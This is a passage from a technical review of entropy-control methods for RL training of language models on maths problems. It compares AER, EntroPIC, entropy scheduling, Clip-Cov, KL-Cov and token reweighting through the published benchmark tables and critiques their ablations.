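Zhang and colleagues set $g_0=0.2$ in their main runs. With 16 responses per prompt, a prompt with no right response gets the full coefficient $c_t$. One right response reduces the coefficient to 69% of that, two to 38% and three to 6%, and from four upward there is no bonus. (For $g_0=0$, a special case in the formula gives the full coefficient to prompts with no right response and nothing to the rest.)

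The bonus is therefore strongest in groups with no correct response, where no reward gradient opposes it. He et al. remove these groups, but AER needs them and relies on the shared scale to control entropy.

The target is $H^*=f\hat H_0$, where $\hat H_0$ is the entropy at the first training step and $f=0.4$. After each step, the scale changes by

$$c_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\ c_t+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(H^*-\hat H_t)\big),\qquad \eta=0.005.$$

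This rule is close to Skywork-OR1's, with the same step size but an added lower limit. The main difference is that, once entropy has recovered, Skywork-OR1 switches its bonus off at the first reading above the target, whereas AER keeps applying the bonus while $c_t$ shrinks.

To justify a target below the starting entropy, Zhang and colleagues cite a curve that Cui and colleagues fitted to their training runs, $R=-a e^{H}+b$, where $R$ is test performance, $H$ is entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Performance rises as entropy falls, which supports letting entropy fall somewhat. But the curve is highest at $H=0$, so it doesn't justify stopping at 40%, and that choice has to be based on experiments.

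### AER's scores and ablations

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepScaleR, a set of maths problems, with a response limit of about 8,000 tokens. The table gives mean scores over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH500. Clip-Cov is one of Cui and colleagues' methods that act on a small fraction of tokens.

| Method | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@32 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@32 |
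|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.9 | 64.0 | 46.0 | 66.0 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 45.3 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 74.5 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 50.1 | 70.6 | 55.0 | 75.2 |
| AER | 51.1 | 72.5 | 55.4 | 76.0 |

AER leads plain GRPO by seven to ten points, but its lead over Clip-Cov on pass@1 is one point or less. For each run, Zhang and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best pass@1 on AIME 2025, which is one of the four tests, so those scores are probably a little too high for every method.

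With 256 samples per problem, the untrained 8B model solved 50.3% of AIME 2025. Training with AER raised this to 62.8%, while plain GRPO lowered it to 47.1%, so in this case GRPO narrowed the range of problems that the model could solve.

The component ablation on the 8B model includes something that the Skywork-OR1 experiments lack, a tuned fixed coefficient:

| Training method | Mean pass@1 |
|---|---|
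| GRPO | 46.0 |
| With a tuned fixed coefficient | 48.8 |
| With difficulty-dependent coefficients only | 53.7 |
| With the entropy target and adaptive scale only | 53.5 |
| AER | 55.4 |

Adding the entropy target and the adaptive scale beat the fixed coefficient by 4.7 points, but difficulty-dependent coefficients did just as well without a target.

The ablation may not properly separate the two components either. The arm with only the target and scale has the same scores on all four tests as a run from another ablation that used $g_0=1$. If they are the same run, that arm also weighted the bonus by difficulty, because $g_0=1$ makes the coefficient $c_t(1-g(q))$. A prompt that the model always fails would then get ten times the bonus of one that it solves 90% of the time.

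In Shen's comparison of adaptive and constant coefficients, AEnt's adaptive coefficient, which treats all prompts alike, stabilised entropy but did not improve test scores. This suggests that directing the bonus to hard prompts may explain most of the accuracy gain, and that tracking the target may mainly prevent entropy collapse and explosion. A run with an adaptive scale and equal coefficients for all prompts would test this.

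The choice of fraction made little difference:

| Target as a fraction of initial entropy ($f$) | Mean pass@1 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54.3 |
| 0.3 | 54.2 |
| 0.4 | 55.4 |
| 0.5 | 54.8 |
| 0.6 | 54.9 |
| 0.8 | 54.9 |
| 1.0 | 54.1 |
| 1.2 | 53.1 |

Zhang and colleagues see a clear optimum at 0.4 and recommend 0.4 to 0.6. But all the scores from 0.2 to 1.0 are within 1.3 points of each other, a difference that could easily come from random seeds. Even the worst setting scored seven points above GRPO. The result for $f=1$ is also weak evidence against SIREN's anchor, because it is only 1.3 points below the best.

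The difficulty threshold $g_0$ mattered even less, as long as it was below 1. Scores ranged from 55.1 to 55.8 for thresholds from 0 to 0.8, then dropped to 53.5 at 1. The best score came from $g_0=0$, where only prompts with no correct response get a bonus.

To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues kept $f=0.4$ and $g_0=0.2$ and trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on DAPO-MATH-17K. AER outperformed clip-higher throughout, and its final scores were comparable to or higher than GRPO's.

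### EntroPIC's proportional-integral control

A team at Tencent developed EntroPIC to hold entropy at a target without any entropy bonus. The training code sets both the bonus coefficient and the KL penalty to zero, and controls entropy by changing how much certain sampled tokens count. At each step $t$, it computes a weight

$$w_t=K_p\,(H_t-H_{\text{target}})+K_i\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}(H_k-H_{\text{target}}),$$

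with $K_p=1$ and $K_i=0.01$. The first term is proportional to the current gap. The second, the integral term, adds up all the earlier gaps. The weight then changes the advantage of each sampled token according to the token's probability $\pi$:

$$\hat A\ \to\ \begin{cases}(1+w_t)\,\hat A & \text{if }\pi>0.95\text{ and }\hat A>0\\ (1-w_t)\,\hat A & \text{if }\pi>0.95\text{ and }\hat A<0\\ \hat A & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

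When entropy is below the target, $w_t$ is negative. Rewards for near-certain tokens, which lower entropy, then count less, and penalties, which raise it, count more. (The appendix of *EntroPIC* describes the sign the other way round in one place, but the equation and the code agree.)

Suppose entropy is 0.05 nats below the target. At first, $w_t=-0.05$, and the multipliers are 0.95 for rewarded tokens and 1.05 for penalised ones. If the gap stays the same, the integral term adds another −0.05 over the first 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, $w_t$ is −0.55, and the multipliers are 0.45 and 1.55. The code limits $w_t$ to between −1 and 1. At −1, near-certain tokens get no reward and twice the usual penalty.

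The integral term is there because a proportional rule has to leave a gap. Let $e_k$ be entropy minus the target at step $k$, $I_k$ the sum of the earlier gaps, $D$ the drift in entropy that training causes by itself, and $C$ how strongly entropy responds to the weight. The paper's model of training is then roughly

$$e_{k+1}=e_k-C\,(K_p e_k+K_i I_k)+D.$$

With $K_i=0$, entropy stops changing when $e=D/(CK_p)$. If training pushes entropy down, $D$ is negative and entropy settles below the target, because the proportional term opposes the drift only when there is a gap. SIREN's entropy settled below the anchor for the same reason. With the integral term, the sum keeps growing until it cancels the drift by itself, so the gap can close completely.

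According to EntroPIC's theorems, the proportional term is enough for on-policy training, but off-policy training also needs the integral term. The on-policy result assumes that drift is zero when $w_t=0$. In the paper's own on-policy GRPO run, however, entropy dropped significantly after 1,000 steps, so a proportional term alone would probably leave a gap between entropy and its target there too. This matters little in practice because EntroPIC uses both terms by default.

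### How well does EntroPIC hold its target?

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B-Base, which the team had first trained briefly on worked answers. In the plots, entropy stays close to the target of 0.1 nats in both on-policy and off-policy training. With the proportional term alone, it does not stay near the target off-policy. *EntroPIC* does not report the average or largest deviation. In another run, the team switched the controller on late in GRPO training, when entropy was about to collapse, and the controller still stabilised it.

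The team tried applying the weight to all tokens, to those above 0.5, and to those above 0.95. Training was steadiest with the 0.95 threshold, which restricts the weight to near-certain tokens.

Better entropy control coincided with higher scores in the off-policy runs, which took four gradient steps per batch. Mean accuracy over six maths tests was 49.3% for GRPO, 52.2% with the proportional term alone and 54.7% with both terms.

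The team then trained for 2,000 steps with each of three targets. $N$, the number of samples per problem, is 32 for AIME and AMC and 4 for the other tests.

| Target (nats) | Mean avg@N | Mean pass@N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.4 | 72.5 |
| 0.2 | 56.3 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 56.0 | 75.5 |

A higher entropy target lowered average accuracy by up to 1.4 points and raised pass@N by up to 3.0 points. Both trends were in the expected direction, but most of the gain in pass@N came from four AIME problems, two from each year.

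Results at the same target differ by at least as much. In the main on-policy comparison, EntroPIC with a target of 0.1 scored 58.7 on avg@N and 77.0 on pass@N, 1.3 and 4.5 points higher than in the table. The main comparison uses each method's best checkpoint, which could explain the difference.

This also makes it hard to say whether EntroPIC beats Skywork-OR1's rule, which scored 56.9 on average accuracy and 75.2 on pass@N in the same comparison. EntroPIC's main result is 1.8 points higher on both measures, but its 2,000-step run is only 0.5 higher on average accuracy and is 2.7 lower on pass@N. The comparison used the published default settings for Skywork-OR1's rule, so the two runs probably had different targets too.

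### Should the target change during training?

A high entropy target keeps the model exploring different responses, while a low one makes it more reliable on what it already knows. *Entropy Scheduling in Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Wang, Tissue and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a high target first and a low one later, much as trainers keep the learning rate high for most of a run and lower it at the end.

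One set of runs held entropy at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 nats. On MATH500, low entropy was best for pass@1, and the best level for pass@$k$ rose gradually as $k$ increased. This agrees with *EntroPIC*'s three targets, and it means that the best target depends on what the trainers want to maximise.

An earlier pilot study compared three runs on Qwen2.5-7B. Entropy fell from the start in the first, stayed high in the second, and stayed high until a late fall in the third. The first run led early and then stalled. The second overtook it, and the third beat the second at the same number of steps. The pattern was the same whether entropy was kept high with clip-higher, a KL penalty or a fixed entropy bonus with $\lambda=0.0015$, which was removed for the last phase.

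The late fall in entropy raised pass@k for small $k$ but lowered it for large $k$, so the model lost some variety and became more reliable. Wang, Tissue and colleagues suggest either holding entropy between 0.3 and 0.5 nats and letting it fall over the last 10% of training, or lowering it along a cosine curve. If the goal is high pass@k at large $k$, the final phase should be shorter.

Their most striking example starts from DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model, which had finished training with high entropy. Training it for 40 more steps with the upper clipping limit lowered from 0.28 to 0.2 raised its AIME 2024 score from 50.9% to 54.9%. They don't show a matching run that kept the limit at 0.28, so some of the gain may come from the extra steps.

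*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) proposes Entrocraft, a method meant to make entropy follow a curve that trainers choose in advance, just as they choose a learning-rate schedule.

### Raising or lowering entropy as needed

*Demystifying Entropy Control in LLM RL Training* (ICML 2026) adjusts entropy without setting a target level. In earlier work, some researchers improved results by raising entropy and others by lowering it. The paper proposes that this conflict is explained by entropy discrepancy, the divergence between the distributions of correct and incorrect samples. Its plain-language summary describes this as roughly how much the model's uncertainty differs between problems it tends to solve and problems it tends to fail. The method raises entropy when the discrepancy is large and lowers it when the discrepancy is small, so the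 entropy coefficient changes sign during training.

This may be because a bonus's gradient is close to zero on tokens where the model is already certain. If a model is certain when it succeeds and uncertain when it fails, a bonus mostly changes the failures. If it is equally uncertain in both cases, a bonus also disturbs the successes, and it may be better to make the model more decisive. AER aims for a similar separation by giving easy prompts no bonus.

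The reported gains in pass@K over vanilla RL are 6.7% on AIME 2024 and 17.52% on puzzle tasks. The AIME figure is probably in percentage points, since two of the test's 30 problems are 6.7%. Vanilla RL has no entropy control, so part of the gain could come from having any entropy control, not from switching direction at the right time. The abstract also reports that the method consistently outperformed recent reasoning methods, but it doesn't give the margin.

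### Comparing the controllers

The table leaves out the ICML method, whose abstract only outlines the switching rule. "Settings" counts the numbers trainers must choose, including the target.

| Controller | What it changes | When entropy is low | When entropy is high | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1 | bonus coefficient | adds 0.005 per reading | bonus off at once | 2 |
| AEnt | bonus coefficient | adds an amount proportional to the gap | coefficient shrinks to a positive minimum | 8 |
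| SIREN | squared penalty | bonus proportional to the gap | pushes entropy down | 3 |
| AER | bonus coefficient on hard prompts | adds 0.005 per reading | subtracts 0.005 per reading | 3 |
| EntroPIC | weight of near-certain tokens | uses the gap and the sum of past gaps | pushes entropy down | 4 |
| Entropy scheduling | upper clipping limit | adds a fixed step | subtracts a fixed step | 6, plus the schedule |

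All of these controllers act with some delay because, as Wang, Tissue and colleagues point out, a changed setting affects entropy only after several training steps have changed the model. Their controller adds to the delay by averaging entropy over a window of recent steps, which makes it less sensitive to noise. They call it a simple PID controller, but it uses only the sign of the gap, as Skywork-OR1 does. A standard PID controller also responds to how large the gap is and how fast it is changing. EntroPIC's published code updates the weight without such averaging each time it computes the loss, so the weight can change between gradient steps on the same batch.

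Delay causes overshoot when a controller's coefficient builds up over past readings. Suppose entropy stays 0.1 nats below the target for 100 readings and then recovers. The stored coefficient in Skywork-OR1 and AER would reach 0.5 if it started at zero. Skywork-OR1 removes the bonus at the first reading above the target. AER takes 100 such readings to bring the coefficient back to zero, although it applies the bonus only to hard prompts. AEnt's coefficient would have stopped at its upper limit, which is 0.009 for the first of Shen's models.

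In EntroPIC, the sum of past gaps would still contribute −0.1 to the weight, so the multipliers would be 0.9 and 1.1. This push is mild, but entropy has to spend time above the target to cancel any part of it that isn't needed to offset the drift. Long deviations are riskier because the code limits the weight but not the sum, which can keep growing after the weight reaches its limit.

SIREN stores nothing, so it can't overshoot for this reason, but it leaves a permanent gap between entropy and the target. Like EntroPIC and entropy scheduling, it can push entropy down after an explosion, whereas the other three controllers can only weaken or remove a bonus.

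A method with fewer settings doesn't necessarily need less tuning. Skywork-OR1 has only two, a target and a step size, but the right target depends on the model and the temperature. AER replaces that target with a fraction that worked about equally well over a wide range of values. EntroPIC advises setting the target carefully for each model and task, and lists this as a limitation.

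## Does keeping entropy up improve results, and is a bonus the best way to do it?

Higher entropy fairly often raises pass@k, but it has no consistent effect on average accuracy. A bonus isn't clearly better than other ways of preserving entropy. Two methods that change how training treats certain tokens did about as well as a bonus or slightly better, and on-policy updates slow entropy collapse without adding a term to the objective.

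### The case from a fitted curve

The main quantitative argument for preserving entropy comes from Cui and colleagues. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and programming problems, with neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty. In these runs, validation accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ closely followed

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. With these two constants, the curve fits more than 200 measurements. For Qwen2.5-7B, three algorithms that estimate advantages differently all gave the same curve. In the Qwen2.5 family, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in programming.

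At zero entropy, the formula gives $R=b-a$, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling. In their view, the model gains accuracy by giving up entropy and stops improving when it has none left. In the four-step GRPO run by Jin and colleagues, entropy fell from 0.37 nats to 0.018. If the run followed a curve of this form, that fall would have brought 96% of the available improvement.

The curve peaks at zero entropy, so it doesn't by itself support keeping entropy high. Preserving entropy helps only if the intervention moves training onto a better curve, one where the model reaches the same accuracy with more entropy left. We can't tell from the fit whether that happens, because it covers only runs without intervention. Accuracy and entropy also both change steadily during training, so they could track each other without either causing the other. Cui and colleagues caution that the relationship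 may not be universal, since other researchers saw different entropy patterns with other models or with off-policy data.

### Accuracy can rise without a fall in entropy

Jin and colleagues tested whether a model's entropy has to fall for its accuracy to improve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Skywork-OR1's adaptive rule and set the target to the model's entropy before training, 0.3657 nats. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook the accuracy of a run without the rule, which had improved quickly and then levelled off.

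With the rule, mean avg@64 over five maths tests rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, and entropy ended at 0.31 nats. GRPO without a bonus gained almost as much, 24.6 points, while its entropy fell to 0.018. If both runs had followed one curve of the form Cui and colleagues fitted, the run with the rule would have gained only about 4.6 points. The model can therefore improve without using up its entropy. This doesn't contradict the original fit, which excludes such interventions.

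Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and test scores, then repeated the analysis with six trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Test | Qwen, avg@64 | Qwen, pass@64 | Llama, avg@64 | Llama, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 | −0.09 | 0.39 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.46 |
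| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 | −0.03 | −0.31 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 | 0.03 | −0.26 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 | −0.49 | −0.12 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.89 | −0.19 | −0.54 | −0.89 |
| IF-Eval | 0.63 | −0.32 | −0.83 | 0.46 |

For Qwen, higher entropy went with higher pass@64 on every maths test, but its correlation with avg@64 ranged from strongly negative on LiveCodeBench to fairly strongly positive on IF-Eval. For Llama, the IF-Eval correlation was negative. The Llama figures are weak evidence, because with six models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

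The strong negative correlation on LiveCodeBench may arise partly because Jin and colleagues sampled every answer at temperature 1. One odd token can break a program, and a model with higher entropy samples more such tokens at that temperature, even if it is equally able to solve the problem. Sampling at a lower temperature would show how much of the correlation remains.

### Confidence and calibration

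Jin and colleagues also measured the average log-probability per token that the model gives to its own right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses were more probable than wrong ones. GRPO made both more probable and narrowed the gap between them, which makes the model's confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A negative entropy coefficient increased this narrowing, and positive coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced it. GRPO also narrowed the gap in Llama.

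Some of this follows from the definitions, because the average negative log-probability of sampled tokens is an estimate of entropy, so higher confidence and lower entropy are nearly the same measurement. The gap can also shrink just because all the log-probabilities move closer to zero. If right responses average −0.2 and wrong ones −0.4, and training shrinks both to a tenth of their size, the gap falls from 0.2 to 0.02, although right and wrong responses are as easy to rank as before. A better test of whether the model has lost information would be how often it gives a right response a higher probability than a wrong one.

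### Taking fewer updates per batch

On-policy training is the simplest alternative to a bonus. He and colleagues took their on-policy baseline, which uses one gradient step per round, and increased this to two or four steps, either by splitting the 64 prompts into smaller mini-batches or by reusing the full batch. Either way, entropy fell to very small values within a few training steps and test scores stopped improving consistently. The on-policy run improved more slowly at first but finished with better scores.

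Smaller mini-batches also make each gradient noisier, which might have caused the worse scores. To test this, He and colleagues ran on-policy training with only 32 or 16 prompts per round. Entropy didn't collapse early in either run, and both eventually beat the off-policy runs with the same mini-batch size. This makes the outdated samples a more likely cause than the noise. Sampling 256 prompts instead of 64 while still taking four steps didn't prevent the collapse and may have sped it up.

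Off-policy updates were less clearly harmful in Jin and colleagues' experiments. Going from one step per batch to four lowered entropy in both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama but had opposite effects on their scores. For Qwen, it raised mean maths avg@64 from 44.1% to 45.0% and lowered pass@64 from 74.4% to 71.3%. For Llama, it lowered avg@64 from 26.0% to 21.4% and raised pass@64 from 53.7% to 57.4%. More than half of Llama's loss in avg@64 came from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems.

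### Changing the clipping limits

If trainers need several updates per batch, they can use clip-higher, which raises the upper clipping limit. He and colleagues tried it with four gradient steps per round. Increasing $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ from 0.2 to 0.25 or 0.265 slowed the fall in entropy and improved test scores. At 0.28, the value *DAPO* recommends, entropy rose sharply and scores didn't improve. A helpful setting and an unhelpful one were only 0.015 apart, so clip-higher can need as much tuning as a fixed bonus.

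*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the lower limit reduces entropy, while removing the upper one raises it. The lower limit stops training from pushing an unlikely token's probability further down, which keeps some alternatives available. In Jin and colleagues' runs with four steps per batch, final entropy was 0.018 nats with both $\varepsilon$ values at 0.2. Lowering only $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ to 0.12, which blocks more of these reductions, gave 0.047 nats, and raising it to 0.28 gave 0.016.

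None of these settings affects on-policy training.

### Blocking the updates that lower entropy most

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, the methods that Cui and colleagues developed after their fixed-bonus runs, act on individual tokens. For each sampled token $y_i$, they compute

$$c_i=\big(\log\pi(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(\hat A_i-\overline{A}\big),$$

where the bars are averages over the batch. This is the token's contribution to the covariance between log-probability and advantage, which predicts how much entropy falls. In the first training step on Qwen2.5-7B, $c_i$ averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

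Clip-Cov randomly picks 0.02% of the tokens from those with $c_i$ between 1 and 5 and removes their gradients. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest $c_i$, the top 0.2% for the 7B model and the top 0.02% for the 32B model, and penalises how far their probabilities have moved since they were sampled.

At an entropy of 0.3 nats, Clip-Cov probably mostly protects unlikely tokens from being penalised, rather than holding back rewards for likely ones as most descriptions suggest. The average log-probability is then about −0.3, so even a completely certain token is only 0.3 above average. Cui and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt, which limits the advantage to about 2.65. A likely, rewarded token can therefore reach a $c_i$ of only about 0.8, too low for Clip-Cov to select it. An unlikely token with a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of −0.58 reaches about 2.5.

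Cui and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5 models with eight gradient steps per round. The means in the table cover seven maths tests.

| Method | 7B, mean | 32B, mean | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| Clip-higher (0.28) | 39.8 | 46.5 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

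(These are plain averages of the individual scores. The averages that Cui and colleagues publish differ by up to 1.3 points, but KL-Cov's lead over GRPO is the same: 2.0 points at 7B and 6.4 at 32B.)

Once GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. Clip-higher also raised entropy and helped early in training, but then became unstable and its scores declined. The 32B gains are among the largest for any method that preserves entropy. But performance didn't track the entropy level that Cui and colleagues imposed, so the gains may come more from which updates they blocked than from the entropy itself.

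### Giving rewarded tokens less weight

Rewarding a typical response lowers entropy, so Jin and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss on tokens with positive advantage by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The entropy-guided version starts at $w=0$, where the model learns only from penalties. It adds 0.05 to $w$ when entropy is above the target of 0.2 nats and subtracts 0.05 when it is below.

Two other versions follow a fixed schedule. The stage-based one uses $w=0$ for the first half of training and then raises it steadily to 1. The epoch-wise one raises $w$ with each pass over the data.

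Unlike an entropy bonus, this doesn't act directly on unsampled tokens. EntroPIC is similar, but it changes the weights of only near-certain tokens and adjusts their penalties as well as their rewards.

### The methods in one comparison

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with all of these methods on the same data, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. All runs except two GRPO runs took four gradient steps per batch. "Other" is the mean of the LiveCodeBench and IF-Eval scores.

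| Training | Final entropy | Maths avg@64 | Maths pass@64 | Other avg@64 | Other pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 | 55.3 |
| GRPO, one step | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 19.0 | 53.2 |
| GRPO, two steps | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 | 19.7 | 52.8 |
| GRPO, four steps | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 | 52.5 |
| DAPO | 0.479 | 44.0 | 73.2 | 19.7 | 50.0 |
| Clip-higher, 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 18.6 | 49.3 |
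| Looser lower limit | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 | 19.8 | 49.5 |
| Tighter lower limit | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 | 19.3 | 51.8 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 | 19.9 | 52.7 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1 | 72.1 | 19.2 | 51.0 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 18.0 | 51.1 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 19.5 | 51.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 19.2 | 51.6 |
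| Entropy term in the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 | 20.5 | 50.7 |
| Non-positive advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 18.7 | 44.3 |
| Non-negative advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 19.6 | 52.5 |
| Random rewarded tokens dropped | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 | 19.8 | 51.9 |
| Reweighting, stage-based | 0.330 | 44.9 | 72.0 | 19.0 | 46.5 |
| Reweighting, epoch-wise | 0.052 | 45.1 | 72.1 | 19.3 | 49.9 |
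| Reweighting, entropy-guided | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 19.4 | 50.0 |

Across the 17 runs with four steps per batch, final entropy correlates strongly with maths pass@64, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts (rank correlation 0.80). It has almost no correlation with maths avg@64, the model's average accuracy over 64 attempts (−0.05).

Runs that ended with nearly the same entropy could differ a lot in average accuracy. Four methods finished at about 0.2 nats, and their maths avg@64 ranged from 43.1% for the adaptive bonus to 45.7% for entropy-guided reweighting. Four others finished between 0.015 and 0.018 nats, with scores from 42.3% to 45.5%. Each range covers most of the table's 3.4-point spread.

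With a target of 0.2, the adaptive bonus scored two points below GRPO without a bonus and 2.6 below reweighting with the same target. With a target of 0.37, it scored 0.4 points above GRPO and 0.3 below reweighting. By the earlier estimate of sampling noise, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 0.35 points from the sampled answers alone. Variation between training runs adds to this, and the table has only one run per method. The advantage of reweighting over a bonus with a well-chosen target is therefore too small to distinguish from noise.

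Dropping the gradients of randomly chosen rewarded tokens gave nearly the same average accuracy as Clip-Cov when both dropped the same share of tokens. Clip-Cov kept more entropy and scored 2.7 points higher on pass@64, so choosing tokens by covariance may help the model keep a wider range of solutions. The method from *Reasoning with Exploration*, which adds an entropy term to the advantage, ended with entropy near zero but still had the second-highest maths average.

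KL-Cov beat GRPO by two points in Cui and colleagues' 7B comparison but trailed it by 1.5 in Jin and colleagues'. The two teams used different models, numbers of updates and test settings. Cui and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 for AIME and AMC and always took the most likely token on the other tests, while Jin and colleagues sampled at 1. Cui and colleagues' settings prevent most of the slips that a high-entropy model makes at temperature 1. Comparing both models at several temperatures would show whether this difference in sampling explains the disagreement.

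On Llama, entropy-guided reweighting held entropy at about 0.2 nats and scored 21.6% on maths avg@64, compared with 21.4% for four-step GRPO. Single-step GRPO scored 26.0% with lower entropy (0.14 nats). In this case, avoiding off-policy updates improved average accuracy far more than counteracting the entropy loss they caused.

Jin and colleagues also trained on smaller and less varied datasets, with one gradient step per batch. Training on 616 similar problems reduced entropy to 0.024 nats, compared with 0.118 for the full set of about 17,000. Avg@64 was one point higher than with the full set, but pass@64 was 4.8 points lower.

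### Entropy of what?

A single average can't distinguish between uncertainty that helps and uncertainty that leads to mistakes. Yu and colleagues therefore split the entropy of complete responses by whether the answer is right ($R=1$) or wrong ($R=0$):

$$H(Y\mid x)=H(R\mid x)+p\,H(Y\mid R=1,x)+(1-p)\,H(Y\mid R=0,x),$$

where $p$ is the chance of a right answer. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the model will succeed, and the others are the variety among right and among wrong responses. Total entropy falls if the model drops wrong approaches, but also if it drops all but one of its right ones.

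Average token entropy splits the same way, but without the first term. Yu and colleagues found that wrong responses had higher token entropy in all 12 of their trained models. The difference remained when they compared right and wrong responses to the same questions, and it was statistically clear in 10 of the 12 models.

When wrong responses have higher entropy than right ones, a rising success rate is enough to lower a model's average entropy. For example, if wrong responses average 0.4 nats and right ones 0.2, raising the success rate from 30% to 70% lowers the overall average from 0.34 to 0.26, even though neither kind of response has become less varied. A controller that holds the average constant would have to raise entropy again, possibly by making right responses less certain.

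Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and two other GRPO variants, EP-GRPO and GTPO. With GTPO, entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training, but the 3B model still solved 61.0% of MATH500 and the 7B model 71.0%, compared with 63.8% and 71.8% with GRPO. For the 3B model, Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies and the highest accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored lower.

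GTPO had the lowest pass@64 at both sizes, at 85.6% and 89.6%, down from 92.8% and 94.8% before training. To find out whether it had lost whole strategies or only different wordings, Yu and colleagues grouped valid, correct solutions by core strategy. They computed an effective number of strategies, which is $e$ raised to the entropy of the distribution over groups. Two equally common strategies count as 2, and a 90-to-10 split counts as 1.38.

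Every trained model lost some of this variety. GTPO kept the least (84% at 3B and 86% at 7B), and EP-GRPO kept the most (nearly 100% and 96%). A fall to 84% is about what happens when two equally common strategies shift to a 79-to-21 split. So although GTPO's token entropy was near zero, it lost only a moderate amount of strategy variety.

Models that kept more strategies usually had higher pass@64. The rank correlation was 0.81 across six methods at 3B and 1.00 across five at 7B. Yu and colleagues call this association exploratory. Their accuracy scores are also noisy because they use only one answer per problem.

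### When the alternatives fail

In the same study, the 7B Clip-Cov run's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. (The study's results table lists 72.8% for the step-3,600 model, presumably from a separate evaluation.) Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. In most groups, all responses then received the same reward, so these groups gave GRPO no learning signal. Clip-Cov could not make up for this because it only removes updates.

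*What Broke & Why* also reports mixed results. One run with Clip-Cov gained an early lead, but its response length later collapsed. In another run, without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed up but accuracy fluctuated. Some other runs had low entropy because the model was becoming more precise in a useful way.

A KL penalty toward a reference model is no safer than an entropy bonus. In He and colleagues' second training stage, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 pulled the model back toward the reference, and accuracy on AIME 2024 then improved little.

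### Cause, by-product or warning sign?

Higher entropy probably improves pass@k. In Jin and colleagues' maths comparison, runs that kept more entropy mostly had higher pass@64, even though the methods compared (bonuses, clipping changes and token-level methods) work in different ways. The mechanism is also direct, since 64 varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one than 64 near-copies. However, the Llama results don't follow this pattern, and variety in wording alone wouldn't help. Jin and colleagues also tested only at temperature 1, so we don't know how much of the lost pass@64 a low-entropy model could recover with a higher sampling temperature.

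Entropy seems to be more a by-product of training than a cause of average accuracy. Off-policy updates can lower both entropy and test scores, but successful learning also lowers entropy because wrong responses become rarer. When trainers intervene to control entropy, the method they use seems to matter more than the entropy level it produces. Low entropy may itself limit accuracy if the policy collapses before it has learned much, because the reward gradient then becomes too small for further progress. The plateaus in He and colleagues' off-policy runs fit this explanation, but learning from outdated samples could also have caused them.

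Low entropy is a useful but unreliable warning sign. An early fall toward zero is a good reason to check pass@k and whether validation scores are still rising. But GTPO reached respectable accuracy with almost no entropy, as did Jin and colleagues' four-step GRPO run, so low entropy alone doesn't justify stopping a run or adding a bonus. Response length, the share of finished answers and the share of groups with uniform rewards would have shown the Clip-Cov failure more directly.

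## Do adaptive entropy targets hold up at scale?

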